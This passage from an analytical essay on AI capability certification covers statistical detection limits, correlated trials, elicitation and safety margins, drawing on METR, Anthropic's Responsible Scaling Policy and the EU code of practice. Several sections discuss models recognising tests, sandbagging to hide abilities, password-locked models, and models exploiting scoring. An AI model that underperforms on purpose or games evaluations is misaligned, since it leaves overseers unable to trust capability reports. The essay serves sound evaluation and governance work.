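A score that only ranks models could also support part of the margin. If repeated tests of the same model have a standard deviation of 2 points, setting the acceptance limit 3.3 points below the capability limit holds false passes from that scatter to 5%, even if nobody knows how much capability a point represents. A ranking can't support a safety factor for untested differences, such as the toxicologists' factor of 10 for variation among people, because that requires knowing how large a difference is.

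The other fields don't fully meet Lewis's standard either. A tenth of the dose does not always carry a tenth of the risk, and a small change in *k* can correspond to a lot of extra uranium or very little. Their limits still work because more of the quantity brings the same hazard closer, as long as everything else stays the same. For AI, even the ranking is in doubt, since GPT-4.5 ranked ahead of o3 on loss but behind it on the benchmarks.

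Defenders of limits on compute or loss could answer that plants handling fissile material also limit a proxy instead of *k* itself. The precipitation tank at Tokaimura had a limit on the mass of uranium, so operators did not have to calculate *k* for each batch. This works because engineers can calculate the highest *k* that a given mass could produce, assuming the most dangerous shape and amount of water, so a limit on mass guarantees an upper limit on *k*.

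Nobody can yet do this for AI, because it would require knowing the greatest ability anyone could draw out of a model with a given loss or amount of training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan as saying that loss tends to set a floor under a model's capability but not a ceiling. A floor can show that a model is over a limit, so loss is useful as an alarm, but certifying that a model is under the limit requires a ceiling.

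Stand-in quantities, such as uranium mass or a model's loss, also fail when other conditions change. At Novosibirsk, the switch to more highly enriched uranium made the same mass more dangerous, and better reinforcement learning makes a model with the same loss more capable. The factory's operators knew they had changed the uranium, but an authority might not hear about a new training method.

### Several abilities, several limits

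Scores on different AI benchmarks tend to rise together, so a general index, such as an average, gives some information about each ability. But a limit usually exists to prevent a specific harm, and an average can hide a high score on the ability that causes it. Suppose testers score two abilities from 0 to 100, and either becomes dangerous at 70. A model with scores of 80 and 20 has the same average as one with 50 and 50, but only the first is dangerous.

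An authority could set the limit on a model's average score low enough to ensure that no single ability reaches 70. With two abilities, any average below 35 guarantees this. With ten, the average would have to stay below 7, because a model might score 70 in one ability and zero in the rest. A limit that low would forbid many harmless models. EPA's reviewers wanted a separate provisional limit for each effect of a chemical, which is analogous to limiting each ability separately.

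For AI, this suggests setting separate limits, each with its own tests, for abilities such as breaking into computer systems, evading monitors and conducting AI research. The tests can measure something easier to interpret than general capability, such as the share of realistic attacks that succeed. A success rate has a true zero, so "a tenth of the limit" has a definite meaning for a fixed set of tasks, but the rate doesn't show how the model would do on harder tasks.

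Some harms require several abilities at once. A model that can find flaws in software but loses track of its work after an hour may be much less dangerous than one that can keep working for a week. If each ability has its own limit, a model just under every limit could pass even if the combination is dangerous, so the authority also needs to test whole tasks that require the abilities together. Each added test raises the chance of a false alarm. If ten independent tests each wrongly fail a safe model 5% of the time, the model has about a 40% chance of failing at least one.

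## Working out what an AI capability test could have detected

Suppose an authority limits how often a model may succeed at breaking into well-defended computer networks. A developer tests a new model on a set of realistic attacks and reports that it never succeeded. Before the authority can use that result, it needs to know how capable the model could be and still fail every attack.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes the abilities a model displays in a test as a lower bound on what it can do. A certificate needs an upper bound. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes establishing an upper bound as the purpose of a capability evaluation. The tester specifies a measure of risk, builds a "proxy task" that resembles the dangerous work or contains easier parts of it, elicits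 the model's best performance on the proxy, and extrapolates from that performance to the risk.

An AI capability test has a detection limit, as a chemical test does. To find it, a tester states the success rate that matters, calculates how many trials it takes to rule that rate out, and checks the test on models known to have the skill. The tester can then report an upper bound on the success rate instead of "not observed".

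### Which success rate matters

The success rate a test needs to rule out depends on how many attempts the authority wants to guard against. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Holding that chance to 5% for someone who makes 1,000 attempts requires a success rate of about 0.005% or less per attempt. Ruling out a higher rate takes about 58,000 trials without a success.

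Few testers could do that for long tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a full evaluation on its software tasks, with about 1,000 runs, typically takes at least one to two weeks, including setup and human review of the results. Even with short prompts, there is a practical limit to how low a rate a test can detect. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the most anyone could run, and compares two possible rates, one half the other. If the higher rate is below about 1 in 70,000, a clean record on all 100,000 prompts will reduce the odds of the higher rate against the lower by less than half. For dangers that rare, Kaur thinks the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

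### The one-sided test

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat the problem as a one-sided test. They start by assuming that the model's true success rate is at or above the limit, *p*₀. The tester runs *n* independent trials, counts *k* successes, and calculates the probability that a model exactly at the limit would succeed *k* times or fewer. If that probability is 5% or less, the tester may conclude that the true rate is below the limit.

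With no successes, this is the zero-event formula again. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 failures in a row, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. The test also allows for a few successes if the tester runs more trials.

| Trials | Successes allowed | Chance that a model at 1% passes | Chance that a model at 0.2% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 55% |
| 473 | 1 | 5% | 76% |
| 628 | 2 | 5% | 87% |
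| 773 | 3 | 5% | 93% |
| 913 | 4 | 5% | 96% |

A model with a true rate of 0.2%, one-fifth of the limit, still fails the shortest test about 45% of the time. Tripling the number of trials cuts that to 4%. The extra trials don't reduce false passes, so a developer confident in its model has more reason to pay for them than the authority does.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their test to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative results came from too few trials to support the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The models may well have lacked the abilities in question, but the tests could not establish it. For example, 40 independent trials without a success give an upper bound of 7% on the success rate, which is too high to support a claim that the rate is below 1%.

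Some evaluations are not meant to certify that a model lacks a capability. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, on five tasks over ten business days, for evidence about whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR's summary says the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in the company's policies. Five pass-or-fail trials with no successes would give an upper bound of 45% on the success rate, at 95% confidence.

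Readers can only make these calculations if a report includes the numbers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard, starting with tests for chemical and biological dangers. It covers what a test measures, how the testers ran it and how the result affected decisions. For a negative result, the most useful additions would be the number of separate tasks, the number of attempts at each, and the upper bound.

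### Stopping early

A tester who checks the results as they come in can often stop before the planned end. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is absent.

The tester picks two success rates to compare, such as the limit of 1% and a comfortably safe 0.2%, and keeps a running ratio of how likely the results so far are at the lower rate to how likely they are at the higher one. The ratio starts at 1. Each failed attempt multiplies it by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008, because a failure is slightly more likely at the lower rate. Each success divides it by 5. The model passes if the ratio reaches 20 and fails if it drops to 1/20.

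A model that never succeeds passes after 373 attempts, and each success adds about 200 more. A model that succeeds twice in its first 29 attempts fails. A model with a true success rate of 0.2% needs roughly 590 attempts on average, about a third fewer than the 913-trial test, which has similar error rates.

The tester has to fix the stopping rule in advance. If a developer instead repeats the 299-trial test until the model passes and reports only the passing run, a model exactly at the limit has about a 10% chance of passing within two runs and a 40% chance within ten.

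### Testing several abilities

Setting a separate limit for each ability raises the chance of at least one mistaken result. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give two corrections. Bonferroni's divides the permitted error equally among the tests, so ten abilities get 0.5% each instead of 5%. At a limit of 1%, each ability then needs 528 clean trials instead of 299. Simes's correction is less strict. It orders the ten *p*-values and compares the smallest with 0.5%, the next with 1%, and so on up to 5% for the largest. In its original form, it supports only the claim that at least one ability is below its limit, which is much less than an authority wants. Statisticians have since built procedures on it that give a result for each ability.

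The authority needs a correction for multiple tests if it issues ten separate certificates and wants all of them to be right. It doesn't need one if it issues a single certificate, and only when the model passes every test. A model that is over the limit on any one ability has at most a 5% chance of passing that ability's test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing them all. Requiring the model to pass every test does raise the number of false alarms, but these burden developers rather than endanger the public.

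### Ten attempts at one task are not ten trials

All of these figures assume independent trials, but repeated attempts at the same task are far from independent. METR normally runs each task six times. Tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours are close to the limit of what OpenAI's GPT-5 can do. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

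If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, the correlation between two attempts at the same task is about 0.67. (Six runs can't distinguish certain success from 90% success, so the real figure is probably somewhat lower.) Survey statisticians meet the same problem when they interview several people in one household, and they correct for it by dividing the sample size:

effective trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*),

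where *n* is the total number of attempts, *m* the number of attempts at each task and *r* the correlation. Six attempts at one task with a correlation of 0.67 count for about as much as 1.4 attempts at different tasks.

If a test makes ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the correlation is 0.5, the 300 attempts count as 300/5.5, or about 55. If none succeeds, the upper bound is 5.3%, not 1%. The table gives the upper bound for 300 failed attempts divided among tasks in three ways.

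| Correlation | 30 tasks, 10 attempts each | 100 tasks, 3 attempts each | 300 tasks, 1 attempt each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 3.0% | 1.0% |

The correction is approximate, because the exact bound also depends on how ability varies from task to task. In one plausible case, where the model can't do most tasks at all and succeeds half the time on the others, the exact bound for 30 tasks is about 5%, which is nearly the same as the corrected figure.

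If a model fails every attempt, the results can't show how correlated the attempts are. The tester has to measure the correlation on a model that sometimes succeeds, or assume that attempts at the same task are fully correlated and count tasks instead of attempts. Tasks can be correlated too. If a dozen of them depend on the same kind of software flaw, a model that can't exploit it will fail them all, much as criticality experiments with the same fuel rods share any error in those rods.

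Writing a new task and checking that it works takes much more work than running another attempt at an existing one. This gives testers a reason to report the number of attempts, which sounds more impressive than the number of tasks. Repeated attempts are still valuable when the danger comes from someone who can try again. If the authority wants to know whether a model could succeed within ten tries, each task with ten attempts counts as one trial. If the model fails all ten attempts on each of 30 tasks, the 95% upper confidence bound on its chance of succeeding within ten tries is 9.5%.

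### Checking the test on a model that has the skill

A chemist adds a known amount of a substance to a sample to find out how much of it the method recovers. An AI tester can run a similar check on a model known to have the skill being tested. The simplest choice is an older or specialised model that people have already seen use the skill. If the test doesn't detect the skill in that model, a negative result for a new model is little evidence that the new model lacks it.

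A harder check uses a model trained to hide the skill. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform like a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Further training on a few high-quality examples often restored the ability in full. When the researchers had no examples but could score the model's answers, reinforcement learning still often worked. Recovery was less reliable without good examples, which could be a problem when a model is more capable than the people who would have to write those examples.

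*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, made the check more like a real inspection. A red team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and a blue team tried to identify the underperforming ones but could not do so reliably. The study recommends that developers train a model on tasks like those in the test before measuring its capability, to remove any hidden underperformance. This fits the earlier result that training restores a hidden skill more reliably than inspection detects one.

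Suppose a planted-skill model succeeds in 80% of trials when it uses its skill freely and in 48% under the test's conditions, a recovery of 60%. If the same share applies to the new model, the tester has to divide the upper bound by 0.6. For the 30 tasks with ten attempts each, the bound rises from 5.3% to about 9%. Treating the 300 failures as independent, without correcting for recovery, gave a bound of only 1%. Alternatively, the tester can plan for the loss by running more trials. Certifying a true rate below 1% then requires ruling out a measured rate of 0.6%, which takes 498 independent trials instead of 299.

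Applying the same share to the new model is a large assumption, because further training may remove a deliberately trained hidden behaviour more easily than a weakness or habit that developed in some other way. Chemists have the same worry about freshly added spikes. A handful of planted models is also weak evidence about the next one, since a test that finds the skill in 20 out of 20 could still miss it in up to 14% of similar models.

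The tester also needs the equivalent of a blank, a model that doesn't have the skill. Kaur shows that the value of a negative result depends on how much more often a procedure gets a positive result from a dangerous model than from an acceptable one. Suppose a skilled team would succeed 90% of the time with a dangerous model and 10% of the time with an acceptable one. A single failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If the tester instead used simple prompts that succeed 0.1% of the time with a dangerous model and 0.05% with an acceptable one, it would take about 4,400 failed prompts to provide as much evidence. If the team succeeds 90% of the time with both kinds of model, its failure provides no evidence, despite its high success rate.

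Scoring errors can produce false detections too. If a program wrongly marks 0.5% of failed attempts as successes, a model with no skill has a 78% chance of at least one apparent success in 299 trials. To keep false detections below 5%, the tester would have to ignore results of up to four successes, which would raise the detection limit from 1% to about 2.5%. Checking each success individually is better, and it is practical because there are few of them. METR searches for runs in which the model got its score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, and several people review the suspicious ones. METR also checks whether the model ran out of its token allowance, which would turn a possible success into a failure.

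### The bound applies only to the setup tested

Elicitation can change a model's measured success rate far more than sampling error does. Suppose a model succeeds in 0.2% of attempts with a plain prompt and 5% with good tools and a large computing budget. Its chance of passing the 299-trial test is 55% with the plain prompt and about 1 in 5 million with the tools and larger budget. Both results are correct because each describes a different combination of model and equipment. A spiked sample only partly solves this, because it measures how well the test detects planted skills, and the new model may need a tool or technique that nobody has tried.

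Testers put effort into elicitation. Before its main test, METR tries a model on a small separate set of tasks and chooses a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work. The tasks are separate so that the scaffold isn't tuned to the ones that count. But *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic elicit too little from their own models and disclose too little for outsiders to tell how much ability they missed. It also says the companies often report strong results on dangerous abilities without explaining why those results indicate safety. If the paper is right about disclosure, the companies' reports lack an equivalent of what chemists report as recovery, the share of a substance in a sample that a test measures.

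People who use a model for real work can get more or less out of it than testers do. METR (2026) draws lessons from a randomised trial of AI assistance in biology, and warns that the conditions of such a trial might understate what a model can do in the real world. If a trial found less benefit than a benchmark suggested, this could be one reason. A certifier would be wrong to treat the trial's figure as correct just because the trial's design is more rigorous.

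The difference seems to be reversed for ordinary office and software work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its models do worse on tasks assigned by its employees than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a calculation by Ramez Naam from internal company data. Naam estimated that, at an 80% success rate, models could complete real tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. He found that estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

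A model's unreliability on office work weakens forecasts of automation, but it is less relevant to a capability limit. Employees assign messy tasks with unstated requirements, and a company wants them done reliably. An attacker may need only one success and can choose the task the model does best. An authority that lowered its estimate of a model's ability because office workers found it unreliable would be basing that estimate on the wrong set of uses.

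A useful report states the bound along with the exact version of the model, its tools, its computing budget, the number of attempts and whether the testers could train it. Training access matters because training was the most reliable way to recover hidden skills. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 through an API, which lets outsiders send prompts to a model but usually doesn't let them retrain it as its developer could.

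### A model that recognises the test

Unlike a water sample, whose mercury content stays the same when it reaches a laboratory, an AI model may be able to detect that it is being tested, and may perform worse as a result. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator Apollo Research have all shown that leading models can distinguish tests from real use with high reliability. Some models also reason about how to respond strategically. Deliberate underperformance on a test of ability is called sandbagging.

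A model can recognise a test without underperforming on it, and evidence of recognition is much more common than evidence of underperformance. Students, for example, usually try harder when they know they are taking an exam. But recognition alone makes a good result harder to interpret, as with Fable 5.2's low misbehaviour score in Kaplan's comparison.

Sandbagging weakens a certificate because it makes all the trials fail together. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a dangerous model would recognise the test and fail every task on purpose. Its chance of a false pass is then at least 30%, whether the tester runs 299 trials or 299,000. A clean record could therefore never reduce the odds that the model is dangerous by more than a factor of about 3. Kaur uses information theory to make the same point, that if the model adopts one policy for the whole test, no number of trials can provide more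 evidence than that policy can reveal.

Nobody has a well-founded figure to replace the 30%, so it can't go into the upper bound as correlation and recovery can. The planted-skill studies at least show which precautions help. An upper bound from a test that included training on similar tasks deserves more trust than one from prompts alone, because that training often restored abilities that models had learned to hide. A tester can also compare a model's results in tests and in ordinary use. If the model can do a task for customers but fails a near-identical one in a test, the test understates its ability. This check doesn't work for abilities that customers never use, which include most of those an authority would want to limit.

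### When the test runs out of hard tasks

An instrument's upper limit can also be too low. A bathroom scale that stops at 150 kilograms can show that someone weighs at least that much, but not whether they weigh less than 200.

METR finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time by fitting an S-shaped curve of success against task length and finding where it crosses 50%. Understanding AI explains that this requires a mixture of tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. If a model solves some of the hardest tasks in the set, the results give little evidence of where the curve falls.

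In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was around five hours, and the top of its 95% confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times with the new tasks.

The improvement lasted only a few weeks. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, got an estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of the interval was now more than five times the estimate. Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the test was nearly saturated and that it had become very hard to tell levels of ability apart at the top end.

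A certifier has to use the top of the interval, so Opus 4.6 would not have passed if the capability limit were 40 hours, even though the best estimate was less than a third of that. METR staff were warning people not to rely even on the best estimate. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," David Rein of METR wrote, as quoted by Understanding AI.

The answer also depends on the statistical model. In March, METR (2026) refitted the data with several reasonable alternative models. Most of these lowered the recent estimates for 50% success but often raised those for 80% success. Small modeling choices affect the estimates more when few tasks are left to correct a bad fit.

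On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Readers could safely conclude only that the model's task length was at least about 16 hours. This is a lower bound, the opposite of a chemist's "less than". It can show that a model is over a limit, but it can't be used to certify any limit above 16 hours.

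In November, METR extended the range of its tests by adding tasks that would take a person far longer than the old ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new tests of public models, and the rest of its title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Faisal, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

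At that pace, if the longest tasks in a set are four times as long as those the best current model can complete, models will catch up with them in about seven months. Keeping ahead of the models gets harder as the tasks get longer. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, since few people will spend weeks on a task just to time it. If those estimates are all double the true times, the task lengths that METR reports are doubled too.

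Long tasks are also scarce, which makes it hard to show that a model rarely completes them. Suppose the authority wants to be sure that a model almost never completes tasks of eight hours or more. METR's January set had 31 of these. If a model failed all of them, the upper bound on its success rate would still be 9%, however many times METR ran each one. METR gives a similar reason for not reporting the task length at which a model is 99% reliable. That estimate would need many more tasks, and a few broken ones could badly distort it.

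For the November update, METR also tested abilities that no program can score, by asking models to design new AI evaluations and having its own staff judge them. According to Newsroom America, the staff found none of the designs useful, but they graded the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. There are few tasks of this kind, so the negative result has a high detection limit, and the grades suggest that models may soon produce useful designs.

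## Setting a margin below an AI capability limit and keeping it valid

A capability test measures one model on one day, with the tools and techniques its testers had. By the time anyone relies on the result, the developer may have trained the model further, and users may have found better ways to prompt it. The test may also have missed some of the model's capabilities. A certificate therefore needs an acceptance limit below the capability limit, and a rule for when the certificate stops being valid.

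### A buffer that Anthropic adopted and dropped

Anthropic (2023) tried to quantify that distance in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments. The policy grouped models into AI Safety Levels by the dangerous things they could do, and each level required stronger protections. Anthropic promised to test for warning signs of the next level during training, and to pause if a model's abilities required stronger protections than were in place. The definition of level 3 included a margin, because it covered both models that already had a dangerous ability and models that would gain one from extra work, such as fine-tuning or new tools, costing less than 1% as much as their training.

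The policy also aimed for a buffer large enough that a model that passed its tests would stay below the next threshold even if its effective compute (training compute, adjusted for better algorithms) grew sixfold. Anthropic retested after every fourfold increase, so the buffer was 1.5 times the testing interval.

Anthropic's 6x scaling buffer, which lasted about a year, is the closest the AI field has come to a toxicologist's safety factor. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found that its tests in one domain "were not explicitly designed to establish the 6x scaling buffer". It could not predict a buffer confidently with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company judged the risk minimal because abilities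 were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

The revised policy dropped the number. The changelog in the February edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says this was because the science of evaluations was not mature enough for confident predictions about "the precise buffer we should require". Neither document explains why the number had been six.

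The October revision kept the fourfold trigger for retests but lengthened the alternative trigger, a fixed interval, from three months to six. Anthropic had found that testing every three months led its teams to put frequency ahead of quality. The revision also turned one threshold, for models that can copy themselves and survive unaided, into a "checkpoint". Reaching a checkpoint prompts more tests and faster work on safeguards, but does not automatically require stricter protections. By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model under ordinary safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

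### What the current rules require

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026), in effect since 8 July, gives numbers for one of its thresholds but not for a margin below it. A model crosses the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. The threshold also applies if Anthropic were to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress that AI itself plausibly caused. The words "or expect" provide a little margin because the threshold can apply before the doubling happens. The policy adds that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible, but it doesn't set any.

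Developers who sign the EU's code of practice must include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) ask these developers to define measurable tiers of capability for each serious risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and account for under-elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments, gains in capability after the assessment, and safeguards that people get around.

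That list covers most of what a criticality engineer would want, but it gives no number. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, which leaves the choice of margin to each developer. Developers must describe their margins in a report to the EU's AI Office, so regulators will be able to compare them. According to the European Commission, the AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories meant to make their application of the code coherent, and developing a shared method for setting margins would fit that purpose. Signing is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show that they comply with the underlying law in other ways. It also says that the Commission's enforcement was due to begin in August 2026.

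To reduce the error that the margin has to cover, the code also requires elicitation to match what potential misusers could do, including their tools, fine-tuning and computing time (quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2025, a comparison of eight developers). Testers who fully met this requirement would have little under-elicitation left to correct for.

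Developers sometimes avoid the question of margin by switching on safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic did so in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, before it had determined whether the model needed level 3 protections. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for AI research, but acknowledged that ruling out the threshold capability was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of practice among large developers, lists precautionary safeguards as an option when a model seems able to remove the main obstacles to a serious attack.

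Adding safeguards early is sensible when they are all that crossing a threshold requires, because the developer loses little. This doesn't help with a capability limit that forbids a model altogether. The equivalent precaution there would be to stop early, which requires someone to decide how early.

### An illustrative certificate

One way to work this out is to use the formula for the upper subcritical limit. In the following example, whose inputs are all invented, an authority forbids models that score above 170 on a capabilities index. (Several current models already exceed 170 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, so this limit is only for illustration.) Testers have retested 20 earlier models with better tools and more time, and found that the original scores were too low by an average of 4 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5.

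Those 20 models serve as the equivalent of critical experiments, and their average shortfall is the bias. The tolerance factor for 20 results is 2.396, which gives 95% confidence that at least 95% of similar models have a shortfall no greater than 4 + 2.396 × 1.5, or 7.6 points. The certificate is to last six months and cover whatever the developer does to the model in that time. If the best models gain 14 points a year, the margin needs 7 points for six months of progress. The authority adds another 5 points for errors nobody has identified.

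| Term | Points | Limit so far |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limit | | 170.0 |
| Average shortfall of first scores | −4.0 | 166.0 |
| Uncertainty in the shortfall | −3.6 | 162.4 |
| Six months of progress | −7.0 | 155.4 |
| Unknown error | −5.0 | 150.4 |

The acceptance limit is about 150. The total margin is 19.6 points, which equals 1.4 years of progress. On Epoch's public index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025) are 20 points apart.

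Most developers would consider this rule severe. First scores run 4 points low, so a model that scores 150.4 has a true ability of about 154. A developer whose models improve at the usual pace would therefore have to stop about 13 months before reaching the real limit. Unlike a factory that fails a water test by mistake, the developer would also fall behind any competitor the rule doesn't cover.

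As in the criticality example, more data would barely change the acceptance limit, which would be 149.6 with 10 retested models and 151.1 with 100. Progress and unknown error, the two terms that rest mostly on judgement, make up 61% of the margin.

The score also has measurement error. Epoch AI gives Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 149.9 (interval 146.6 to 152.6) and Qwen3-Max 145.3 (139.5 to 152.5). Both would pass if the authority used only the best estimate but fail if it used the top of the interval. Criticality engineers add two standard deviations to their calculated value before comparing it with the limit, and an AI authority would need a similar rule. Otherwise, developers would have no reason to pay for a precise score.

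### Are earlier models a good guide to the next one?

The 4 points for bias assume that the new model resembles the 20 earlier ones, and there are several reasons to doubt this.

The retests may not have found the models' full ability either. Nobody knows an AI model's true ability, whereas the true *k* in a critical experiment is known to be about 1. If better techniques later raise all 20 models' scores by another 2 points, the true bias was 6, and the acceptance limit should have been 148.4.

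The 20 results are also unlikely to be independent. Models from one developer share training methods, and testers tend to use the same software for every model. The allowance for uncertainty rises from 3.6 points to 4.4 if the 20 models provide only as much information as 10 independent ones, and to 6.3 if they provide only as much as 5.

A new frontier model is by definition stronger than the models the testers have already studied. Suppose the earlier models scored between 110 and 140, and their shortfall grew steadily from 2.5 points at the bottom of that range to 5.5 at the top. The average shortfall is 4, but extending the trend to a score of 150 gives 6.5. Criticality engineers extend trends like this only over short distances, because the trend may not stay linear.

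The Frontier Model Forum describes a simpler way to use earlier models, called relative capability assessment. If a new model consistently scores lower than one the developer has already judged safe to release, the developer can infer that the new model is safe too. This only requires ranking the models, and it works well for those behind the frontier, but a model at the frontier has no stronger predecessor to be compared with.

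The comparison can fail even for weaker models. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model with a qualitatively new ability, such as operating a computer or reasoning at length, may need separate assessment even if it scores lower on traditional benchmarks. Like the uranium solution made with heavy water, such a model can fall within the tested range and still differ in kind from the earlier cases. So could a model that deliberately underperforms, if none of the 20 did.

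An authority could write an area of applicability into the certificate. This area might cover models with the same kind of training, inputs and tools as those in the retests, and the authority could require an extra margin or new retests for any other model. This rule would have excluded the first models trained to reason at length, probably rightly, because nobody had yet measured how far early tests underestimated them.

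### Why not divide by a safety factor?

Toxicologists would set the margin by dividing the limit by a number, but that makes no sense on a capabilities index, which has no true zero. Division works for effective compute, which does have a zero, and Anthropic's sixfold buffer was a safety factor of this kind.

To know how much margin such a factor provides, one needs a law that relates compute to ability, as a dose-response curve relates dose to harm. A rough version can be based on an example in an Anthropic footnote, in which effective compute grows ninefold a year, from three times as much computing and algorithms three times as efficient. If that growth adds 14 points a year, and each multiplication by the same factor adds the same number of points, a factor of six corresponds to about 11 points. This is close to the 12 points that the certificate reserves for progress and unknown error.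 At ninefold growth a year, developers would use up the factor of six in about ten months.

The conversion holds only while the relationship between compute and ability stays the same. Toxicologists don't know exactly how low doses affect people either, but they can check their factors against decades of comparisons between animals and people. AI has a much shorter record, and the relationship has already changed at least once, when developers began to train models to reason. Subtracting points has the same weakness, because a point may not represent the same amount of ability at 150 as at 170. But the certificate's subtraction shows what each part of the margin is for, so people can correct one part when new evidence arrives.

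### How much a model can gain after the test

In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed ways to improve a finished model without expensive retraining, such as better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. Most of those they could measure raised benchmark scores as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some raised them more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. On the crude conversion above, a fivefold increase is worth about 10 points and a twentyfold increase about 19, which is nearly the certificate's whole margin. A sixfold buffer would have been too small for the largest gains.

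How much a later model gains over an earlier one depends heavily on the kind of change made. The table uses Epoch AI scores to compare the gain between related models with the gain expected over the same period from a trend of 14 points a year.

| From | To | Months | Gain | Allowance at 14 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | GPT-4o (Nov 2024) | 6 | 1.5 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Jan 2025) | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 4 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
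| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Jun 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Oct 2024) | 4 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Jun 2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | 11.6 | 9.3 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | o1 | 7 | 14.0 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | o3 | 11 | 18.4 | 12.8 |

Ordinary updates stayed within the allowance, but the changes that produced reasoning models exceeded it. In the clearest case, a certificate issued for GPT-4o in May 2024 on the example's terms would have allowed 12 points for progress and unknown error combined. If o1 was GPT-4o with further training, the developer would have used up all 12 within seven months. The gains in the first three rows are uncertain because each score has an interval several points wide.

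The computing time spent when a model is used also matters. Someone who can check the model's answers can pay for more attempts without any new training, and the developer may not know who that person is.

The certificate's 7-point margin is therefore a compromise. It probably exceeds what a model with fixed weights would gain from better prompts and tools in six months, though nobody has good measurements of this. It may well be too small if the developer can keep training the model under the same certificate. An authority that wants a smaller margin could make the certificate lapse whenever the weights change.

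### When progress speeds up or jumps

The figure of 14 points a year is realistic. Ivanov found 13.3 for the best open models, and Anthropic's trend, on its version of the index, was about 13.6 up to Claude Opus 4.6. But Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with developers' turn to reinforcement learning and reasoning models. An authority that had based its allowance in early 2024 on the previous two years' growth would have made it about half as large as needed.

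If the pace doubled again, to 28 points a year, six months of progress would amount to 14 points and the acceptance limit would fall to 143.4. Anthropic's policy treats a doubling as a threshold, so at least one developer considers it plausible enough to plan for.

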